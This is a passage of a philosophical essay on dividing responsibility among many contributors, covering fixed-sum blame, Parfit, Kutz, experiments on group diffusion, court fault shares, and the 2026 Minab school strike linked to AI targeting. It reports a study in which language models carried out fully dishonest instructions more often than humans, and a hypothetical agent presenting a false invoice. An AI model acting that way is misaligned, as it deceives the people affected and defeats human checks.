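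A company is harder to judge when the misuse is common. Many drivers may stop watching the road when a car steers itself. Their inattention is then normal in the sense of typical, even though the manufacturer and the law forbid it. If inattention belongs among the background conditions, a design that fails to allow for it may be enough to cause a crash by itself. Otherwise, the design only contributes.

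Kaiserman's account leaves open which sense of "normal" to use. For manufacturers, "typical" seems the better sense, because designing a product includes predicting what customers will actually do. Calling the behaviour typical affects how we judge the manufacturer, but it does not make the behaviour permissible, so the driver can still deserve blame for looking away.

### Manipulated bystanders and tired clerks

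Manipulation might still seem to shift responsibility from one person to another. Kaiserman tests this with a runaway trolley that will kill ten people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In a second version, a villain who wants that one person dead sets the trolley going, knowing the bystander will divert it. Some philosophers would say responsibility for the death shifts from the bystander to the villain.

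But the bystander has the same reason for diverting the trolley in both versions and acts on it in the same way. So if he is not responsible when a villain set the trolley going, he is not responsible when it ran away by accident, even though his responsibility cannot then have shifted to anyone else. Kaiserman holds that the bystander is responsible for the death in both versions. The bystander may well deserve praise, since he also saved ten people.

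If the villain instead hypnotises the bystander into pulling the lever, the bystander is not responding to any reason, so he is not responsible. In cases in between, neither the hypnosis nor the wish to save ten people would have been enough alone. The more the hypnosis contributed, the less responsible the bystander is. Kaiserman explains this by how far the bystander was acting on reasons, although it can look as if a fixed quantity of responsibility is moving from one person to another.

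The same reasoning applies to a clerk who has to approve hundreds of payments a day for a software agent. If the agent shows him a convincing false invoice and he reads it before approving, he is responding to reasons, and we should ask whether he ought to have noticed that it was false. If a badly designed approval screen has worn him down until he clicks without reading, he is closer to the hypnotised bystander.

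One test is to replace the other person with a natural cause. A clerk who clicks without reading because of a fever may have the same excuse as the clerk with the bad screen. The designer's fault therefore explains why the second clerk has an excuse, but it is not the excuse itself. The designer can deserve blame for the screen even if the clerk should have asked for a break.

### The case for dividing responsibility

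Many people feel that each person's responsibility shrinks as more people are involved. Chockler and Halpern based their measure of responsibility partly on this intuition. The measure gives each winning voter a lower degree of responsibility in a unanimous vote than in a close one.

Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010), in *Spreading the blame*, found some support for the formula as a description of how people judge. Participants counted triangles in complicated diagrams alongside three computer players, then assigned responsibility for the group's result to each player. The researchers varied how the individual answers combined into that result. Chockler and Halpern's model predicted the participants' judgments best of the models tested.

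Kaiserman suspects that the intuition behind the formula is really the fixed-sum assumption. Chockler and Halpern admit that responsibility may also seem more diffuse when a vote is 100–99 than when it is 1–0, even though every winning vote is decisive in both. The obvious difference is how many people voted for the motion.

This is a good criticism of the intuition but not of the formula, which does not need a fixed total, as the robot accident showed. The formula usefully measures how close each voter came to being decisive, but Kaiserman's case of the two assassins is a reason to doubt that voters who were far from decisive deserve less blame.

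Some theorists of collective responsibility defend another kind of division. They worry about cases in which a company is responsible for a harm but none of its members are. Since punishing the company will also hurt its members, these theorists want the members to bear some responsibility too. They propose that the company's responsibility distributes among its members, so that each acquires some simply by belonging.

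It is unclear whether this portion would replace members' existing responsibility for their own acts or add to it. If it replaced theirs, joining a large organisation could make a wrongdoer less responsible. If it were added, the engineer who wrote only the code for the robot's battery display would bear some responsibility for the collision. Critics of collective responsibility object to results like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that collective responsibility violates principles of individual responsibility and fairness.

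Kaiserman doubts that a group's responsibility has to be divided among its members. When a company pays a fine, its members bear the costs, and some ways of spreading those costs are fairer than others. But we can decide which is fairest without pretending that every member is partly responsible for the harm. The distribution theory is more convincing about duties to repair the damage, which members may have to divide among themselves even if none of them deserves blame.

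### Do people's ratings add up to 100%?

The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun found in 2011 that when people rate how responsible each person is for an outcome, the ratings add up to roughly 100% for two people but not for three or more. This suggests that the fixed-sum assumption is not simply part of what people mean by responsibility.

Norwegian students showed a similar pattern before the 2013 World Chess Championship. They imagined several possible results of the match between Magnus Carlsen and Viswanathan Anand, and rated responsibility for each on a scale from 0 to 10. On average they gave Carlsen 5.9 and Anand 4.6, which add up to 10.5, just above the top of the scale. But they also gave the players' support teams 3.8 and 2.5, and gave further points to chance and to local conditions in India, which brought the total to about 24.

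In *How responsibility attributions to self and others relate to outcome ownership*, Jaquiery, El Zein and colleagues (2022) studied groups of three. In each of 72 rounds, the group chose between two gambles by majority vote, and one member received the result. The 500 participants then rated the responsibility of all three members on scales from 0 to 100. They gave themselves 57 on average and each of the others 64, for a total of about 185. The researchers concluded that such judgments "do not rely on a purely additive process".

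A stricter test is to vary the number of contributors. Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu, in *Responsibility for influencing others*, asked 50 people about clubs in which five members voted on a proposal and three votes were enough to pass it. Participants rated the responsibility of each member who voted for the proposal on a scale from 0 to 10. Members who voted independently scored about 7.6 on average. When the number of supporters rose from three to five, each supporter's rating fell by about 0.14 points. If responsibility had a fixed total, the rating should have fallen by 40%, or about three points.

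The result also fits poorly with Chockler and Halpern's formula, under which a supporter's degree of responsibility would fall from 1 to 1/3. In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues replaced the voters with gears, and the corresponding fall was larger, about 0.7 points. In a third, where a mentor had advised some of the voters, they found no clear effect of the number of supporters. Mentors got higher ratings than other voters, although every vote counted equally.

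People can make their judgments add up to a fixed total if researchers require it. Forsyth (2002) asked members of pairs and larger groups to divide a limited number of responsibility points among themselves. Jurors do much the same when they fill in a verdict form. Because the form requires their percentages to total 100%, we can't tell from the total whether they think of blame as a fixed quantity.

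These findings differ from *over-claiming*, in which group members' estimates of their own contributions to a joint task add up to more than 100%. In *Many hands make overlooked work*, Schroeder, Caruso and Epley attributed this partly to people's focus on their own work, and predicted that it would increase with group size. The claims totalled more than 140% in some teams of eight or more, according to Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #40*. Students over-claimed less if they first estimated what the others had done.

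Over-claiming must be a mistake, because a team's members cannot together have written 140% of a report, but a responsibility total of 185 need not be. Nobody told participants that the three scales were parts of a whole, and they may have meant that each member was fairly responsible, which can be true of all three.

Other evidence shows that people do treat members of a group more leniently. *Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations* (Keshmirian, Hemmatian and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 1,002 participants judged people who acted either alone or in a group. In one story, Stacey realises that a climbing harness is faulty but straps Kate into it anyway, and Kate falls to her death. In the group version, two friends do this with her. Participants recommended less punishment for a member of a group than for someone who acted alone, whether the death was intentional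 or accidental.

Participants did not recommend less punishment for group members when a murder attempt failed. The reduction was also much smaller in a later experiment about acts that disgusted people without causing much harm, such as desecrating a grave. Keshmirian and colleagues infer that people regard each member of a group as less of a cause of the harm. The results count against Zimmerman's view as a description of ordinary judgment, and fit Kaiserman's view at least where the harm needed everyone's contribution. They do not show that people divide a fixed total, since recommending somewhat less punishment for each of three people is different from dividing one punishment by three.

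These experiments are good evidence that the fixed-sum assumption is not part of ordinary thinking, which matters if its defenders appeal to common sense. But they don't show what anybody deserves, because ordinary thinking can be wrong. Jaquiery and colleagues found that participants gave higher ratings to whichever member happened to receive the result, 63.9 on average against 60.4, although that member had no more control over it than the others. Hardly anyone would argue that this member deserved a higher rating.

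### What a court's percentage measures

Compensation has a fixed total, even if blame does not. If two assassins were each fully responsible for a death and each paid the victim's widow in full, she would receive twice her loss, so a court must assign each of them a fraction of the payment.

Punishment has no such total to divide. A judge sentencing two burglars for the same break-in does not give each of them half of one burglar's sentence. A regulator could likewise fine each of the three robot companies according to its own conduct, and the jury in the Tesla case did not have to split punitive damages between Tesla and the driver. The press and the public can blame both Uber and its safety driver for Elaine Herzberg's death.

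A percentage of fault still gives some information about blame, because courts consider how badly each party behaved. But it only shows how blameworthy the parties are relative to one another. Suppose we could score each robot company's blameworthiness from 0 to 10, and the court based its percentages on those scores alone.

| | Developer | Maker | Courier firm | Court's percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
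| All three careless | 4 | 6 | 10 | 20%, 30%, 50% |
| All three half as blameworthy | 2 | 3 | 5 | 20%, 30%, 50% |
| Only the developer careless | 4 | 0 | 0 | 100%, 0%, 0% |

The first two rows give the same percentages, although every company in the second deserves half as much blame. Between the first row and the third, the developer's percentage rises from 20% to 100% while its blameworthiness stays the same. Percentages in real cases are an even less reliable guide to blame, because American juries also weigh the strength of the causal connection, and a company may be closely connected to an accident without having behaved very badly.

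A court's percentage is therefore best understood as a way to divide damages that takes relative blame into account. The robot's developer can cite its 20% when the maker asks it for more money, but the figure would not show a safety regulator that the developer was only slightly at fault. The regulator would have to look at what the developer knew about its software, how it tested the software, and what it could have done for $90,000.

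## Do small shares leave everyone with almost no responsibility?

The court found the robot's developer 20% at fault. If its 200 engineers divided that equally, each would have 0.1% of the fault and owe $1,000 of the pedestrian's $1,000,000. Hiring another 200 engineers would halve each bill to $500 without making the software safer. This effect, in which each contributor's responsibility shrinks as others join, is called dilution. If dilution is real, a large enough team could injure people and leave each member with almost no responsibility.

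An essay on the website of Indiana University's philosophy department illustrates the worry with Shirley Jackson's short story "The Lottery", in which a village draws lots and stones the loser to death. The village has about 300 people, so if they share the blame for a killing equally, each has 1/300 of it. A murderer could then escape guilt by recruiting helpers. If he got a million people to each drop a grain of sand into a pit where his rival was trapped, nobody would be significantly guilty.

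Dilution of responsibility could mean that each person deserves less blame, that people feel less responsible and behave worse, or that each person pays too little for the payment to influence them. These claims need separate evidence, because a person may deserve full blame without feeling any, or feel terrible about a harm she does not have to pay for.

### Shares of a rescue

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argues against the Share-of-the-Total View, which holds that each member of a group produces an equal share of what the group produces. Suppose four people must stand on a platform to raise a lift and save 100 trapped miners. Four others are already going, and you could save ten different people by yourself. If you join the four, your share is 20 lives, so on this view you should join them, even though ten people would then die needlessly.

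In another case, 100 miners will die unless you join three other rescuers, but you could instead save 50 people elsewhere. Your share of the miners would be only 25, so on this view you should leave, and 50 more people die than if you had stayed. Parfit concludes that you should ignore shares and compare what will happen if you act with what will happen if you don't. If an engineer's report of a fault would prevent an accident, she should therefore count all of the pedestrian's injuries when deciding whether to make it, not 0.1% of them.

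This is convincing about what to do beforehand but less helpful about blame afterwards. When two gunmen each fire a fatal shot at the same moment, neither makes a difference to whether the victim dies. Parfit answered in 1984 that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. He defined the group responsible as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. In the robot accident, that group is the developer alone. It excludes the maker and the courier firm, which were both careless but could have prevented the accident only together.

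Parfit later abandoned this approach. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft from 1988, he wrote that he had been mistaken and that we never need to appeal to what groups do together. He held that only individuals can deserve blame, and that any blame they deserve depends on what they intended and tried to do, not on how much harm resulted. He also thought that whether an act is wrong, in the sense that matters for blame, depends on what the person had reason to believe. A manager who overloads a robot without checking its brakes risks other people's safety, however many others are also careless.

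### A thousand harmless torturers

Parfit's best-known case of dilution involves harms too small to notice. A thousand torturers each have one victim, and each turns a switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but the thousand turns together cause severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

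Parfit thinks each torturer still acts just as wrongly. If pain can become worse by an amount too small to notice, each torturer adds a thousandth of the pain to each of a thousand victims, which adds up to torturing one person. A thousand presses of the button clearly make the pain worse, and it is hard to see how they could if each unnoticeable change did not make it worse at all. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees that we should not ignore such effects, but finds Parfit's three main arguments highly questionable.

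The sum comes to a whole torture because there are as many victims as torturers, so this reasoning does not help with the Lottery, where 300 people kill one. It may help with software, which can injure many people in the same way, because a large team dilutes responsibility much less when its product also has many victims. If the robot developer's fault contributed to 200 accidents like the pedestrian's, each engineer's equal share of the damages would be $200,000 instead of $1,000.

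### Taking part and being a cause

The Indiana essay answers the Lottery more directly, arguing that sharing responsibility does not dilute it. On this view, every villager who throws a stone is as responsible as a lone killer, as in Zimmerman's view of the two assassins.

This answer works for the villagers because they all knowingly take part in a killing, but the engineers were trying to build a robot that delivered parcels. Holding all 200 fully responsible for the collision would be as implausible as giving each of them a thousandth of the fault.

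In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people who intentionally take part in a group's wrongdoing are accountable for what the group does, whether or not their own part made a difference. One of his examples is the bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that any single crew could say the city would have burned without them. Kutz replies that the crew still joined in destroying the city.

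This explains why a villager cannot excuse himself by pointing to the other 299. It applies to the engineers only if they joined in something wrong. If the company decided to release a robot that it knew would fail to detect pedestrians, those who knowingly prepared the release share responsibility for the consequences. An engineer who had no idea there was a problem does not, even if she worked alongside them.

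Kutz's critics object to separating responsibility from causation. Petersson (2013), in *Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement*, argues that a person must be causally involved in a harm to share responsibility for it. He thinks Kutz too quickly concludes that a person who made no difference was not a cause, since people can be causally involved in other ways. He also points out that some harms, perhaps including climate change, come from people who share no plan or organisation. Without a causal requirement, nothing would determine which of these people share responsibility.

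Petersson accepts that small effects may matter when we decide how much blame somebody deserves. He denies only that they show causation is unnecessary. This seems right, and it gives the sensible result for the engineer who wrote the battery display. She worked for the company and helped build the robot, but her code had nothing to do with the collision.

None of these philosophers gives a reason to divide the developer's 20% by 200. That calculation gives the battery engineer the same blame as an engineer who approved the detection software after seeing it fail. The second engineer's blame would not fall if the company doubled its staff, unless the extra staff gave her a good reason to rely on somebody else's tests.

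### Eight people and eight mice

Even if blame does not shrink, people may behave as though it does. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk and Szech (2017) had participants, mostly students, choose between receiving €10 and saving the life of a mouse. The mice were healthy surplus laboratory animals, and participants learned afterwards that the laboratory would have killed them all if not for the experiment.

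Of the 124 people who decided alone, 46.0% took the money. Another 128 people decided in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Each person who chose the money received it, and one such choice was enough to kill all eight mice. In these groups, 58.6% took the money, a statistically significant increase, and every group killed its mice.

The second result is due mostly to the rule that one person was enough to have a group's mice killed. If people in groups had behaved exactly as people did alone, about 99% of groups would still have killed their mice, so the change in behaviour added very little. A company that lets any one of eight managers approve a dangerous release has a similar problem, even if all eight are as conscientious as they would be alone.

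People took the money more often when they thought somebody else would. Of the 17 who predicted that nobody else in their group would take it, only one took it. Some may have adjusted their predictions to excuse their choice. Falk and Szech partly addressed this by asking uninvolved people to predict the results of a similar experiment about charity. The uninvolved people's predictions closely matched the participants' predictions.

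In the charity experiment, people chose between keeping €10 and giving €15 to children with cancer. Of those deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% of those in groups where one refusal cancelled everyone's donation. When group members decided in turn and could see the earlier choices, 72.1% kept the money, but the difference between the two kinds of group was not statistically significant. The first person to choose behaved much like someone deciding alone. The later journal article, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), also reports significantly more killing in groups in the mouse experiment.

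These experiments mainly test the excuse that the harm will happen anyway. People who share a decision also behave worse when each of them could prevent the harm. *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) describes an earlier experiment by Dana and colleagues in which two people decided how to divide money with a third. The selfish division went ahead only if both chose it, so either could have stopped it. Of the people deciding in pairs, 65% chose it, compared with 26% of people deciding alone. If the choices within pairs were independent, about 42% of pairs would have imposed the selfish division, which is still more than the 26% of people who imposed it alone.

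The effect does not seem to grow in proportion to the number of people. In another experiment that Kirchkamp and Strobel review, people gave away 27.8% of their money when deciding alone, 11.6% when there were two givers and 8.8% when there were three. Most of the drop came with the second giver. Part of the drop may be reasonable, since a recipient with several givers needs less from each.

### Sharing a decision with a machine

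Kirchkamp and Strobel tested whether a machine partner makes people more selfish than a human partner does. Participants chose between an equal division, in which everyone received €10, and an unequal one, in which the deciders received €12 each and the recipient €2. Some decided alone, some with another person, and some with a computer that chose selfishly as often as people had in an earlier session. As in the experiment by Dana and colleagues, the unequal division took effect only if both deciders chose it.

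Having a computer as a partner made no difference to how responsible or guilty people felt, and the effect on their choices was small and not statistically significant. The highlights of the published article, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019), do report more selfish choices when people shared the decision with a computer than when they decided alone. But people behaved much the same with a human partner, so the computer does not seem to give them a special excuse. The finding about feelings is less certain, because a conference version by Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017) reported a strong effect on perceived responsibility.

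People also behave differently when they are one of many sources of a machine's training data. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) had participants make 30 decisions about dividing money with a partner. An algorithm trained on these decisions then made a 31st, which determined half of the pair's total earnings. For some participants, the algorithm was trained only on their own decisions, and for others it was also trained on those of 99 other people.

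Participants chose more selfishly when they were one of a hundred sources, and also when they were one of two. One explanation is that they had less to gain from teaching the algorithm to be generous or selfish. To check this, the researchers had some participants train an algorithm alone for a different pair, so its decision could not affect their own earnings. These participants behaved much like those who trained an algorithm alone for themselves, which suggests that influence over the result mattered more than money. People who rate examples for a commercial model are in a similar position, although they usually earn the same whichever answer they give.

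Delegating a task gives people another way to distance themselves from the outcome. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., *Nature*, 2025), people reported die rolls for money, and higher numbers paid more. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Only 12% to 16% were honest when they could instead set a machine's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. Honesty fell much less, to about 75%, when they had to give the machine explicit rules for what to report.

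This suggests that people cheat more readily when they do not have to give explicit instructions to cheat. It does not show that machines are always more tempting than human agents, because participants who wrote instructions in ordinary language did not consistently ask machines to cheat more than they asked people to. The larger difference was that the language models carried out fully dishonest instructions much more often than human agents did. A manager who tells a software agent only to "increase sales" may therefore feel less responsible and meet less resistance than one who tells an employee to lie.

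### Bills too small to change behaviour

Small payments can fail to deter people even if everyone feels fully responsible. Suppose one of the robot's engineers knows that its software misses pedestrians. She could get the fault fixed by writing a report, but that would take her a weekend, which she values at $1,000. If she says nothing, the chance of an accident is one in five and her equal share of the damages would be $1,000, so staying silent costs her $200 on average. If she cares only about money, she will not write the report, even though it would prevent an average loss of $200,000.

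Companies face the same problem. If the developer is liable for 20% of the damages, it can expect to pay $40,000, but avoiding its failure would cost $90,000. If the other companies did nothing, the developer would have to bear more than 45% of the loss for the precaution to save it money. Even under joint and several liability, it could expect to pay only $80,000.

The table compares some ways of making the engineer's responsibility large enough to influence her. The last row assumes that inspectors find half of all failures to report, whether or not there is an accident.

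| Rule | Engineer pays | Average cost of silence | Worth writing the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share of the developer's damages | $1,000 after an accident | $200 | No |
| Minimum share of 1% of the loss | $10,000 after an accident | $2,000 | Yes |
| Undivided penalty for hiding a known danger | $10,000 after an accident | $2,000 | Yes |
| Fine for breaking a duty to report | $3,000 if discovered | $1,500 | Yes |

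Even small minimum shares can add up to more than the total damages. If each of the 200 engineers owed at least 1%, together they would owe at least $2,000,000, twice the pedestrian's loss. The court could reduce their payments, but that would dilute their responsibility again. It could also apply the minimum only to engineers who were at fault, but then it would have to identify them, and it might as well punish them for what they did.

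A penalty avoids this difficulty because punishment has no fixed total, so nobody could lower her own fine by involving a colleague. But a penalty for hiding a known danger rewards ignorance. An engineer who suspects that the robot fails at dusk would face less legal risk if she never tested it then. The rule would have to cover people who deliberately avoid finding out, and deliberate avoidance is harder to prove than knowledge.

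Duties to report or refuse apply before anyone gets hurt, and they fit the experimental evidence. Falk and Szech advise organisations to give responsibility to individuals and avoid group decisions in which the least scrupulous member can bring about the bad result. A company could give one named engineer the duty to refuse a release that fails its pedestrian tests, and stop managers from finding someone else to approve it.

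Such duties work only if the organisation responds properly. The code of ethics of the US National Society of Professional Engineers already requires engineers to notify their employer, and other authorities where appropriate, if somebody overrules their judgment in a way that endangers life. An engineer who expects to be fired for doing this stands to lose far more than $1,000, so a modest fine for staying silent will not persuade her to report. She needs protection from retaliation, and somebody must have a duty to read her report and act on it, or the report will only record that the company was warned.

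### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the US airstrike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that about 120 children were killed.

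The US military was using Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir that reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Maven, as publicly described, is not autonomous in the sense used here, because a person is supposed to approve each strike. The case is still a good test of whether responsibility becomes diluted, because so many people and organisations may have contributed.

Press reports citing American officials point to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Chinese news outlet ifeng (2026), relaying American coverage, gives more detail. The military had identified the site as a military facility years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central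 Command, which directed the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated information.

These accounts describe an internal inquiry that the Pentagon had not published by late November, although members of Congress had demanded its findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). AI's role therefore remains unresolved. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site as a target, but that would not show whether the software made its own error or repeated one in the data.

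The companies' statements concern different parts of the process. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence (ifeng). Palantir also says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, 2026, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*). David Petraeus, a retired American general, also believes a human made the final decision in this case.

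Even if all of this is true, perhaps nobody had the job of checking whether the building was still a military target. The analysts may have thought that recording the change was enough, and the Central Command staff may have thought that the software would catch old information. If so, the problem was that nobody had been assigned the check, and dividing the blame among everyone who handled the file would hide that. It would also give an analyst who correctly noticed the football pitch the same share as an officer who ignored a warning, if any officer did.

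Even if Palantir described its contract accurately, its responsibility would still depend on whether it knew that military staff relied on Maven to find outdated intelligence, and on what it had told them about the system's limits. Similarly, Amodei's point about human decisions depends on what the human could check. According to Newsweek, Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. If ten officers had divided the approvals equally and worked without a break, each would have had about 14 minutes per target.

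A duty to refuse unlawful strikes would not have helped an officer who had no reason to think the site was a school. A duty to report might have helped in 2019, if it had required the analysts to correct the main database and someone else to confirm the correction. Before the strike, the military could have required a named officer to compare each target with recent images, and given that officer the time and authority to remove targets from the list.
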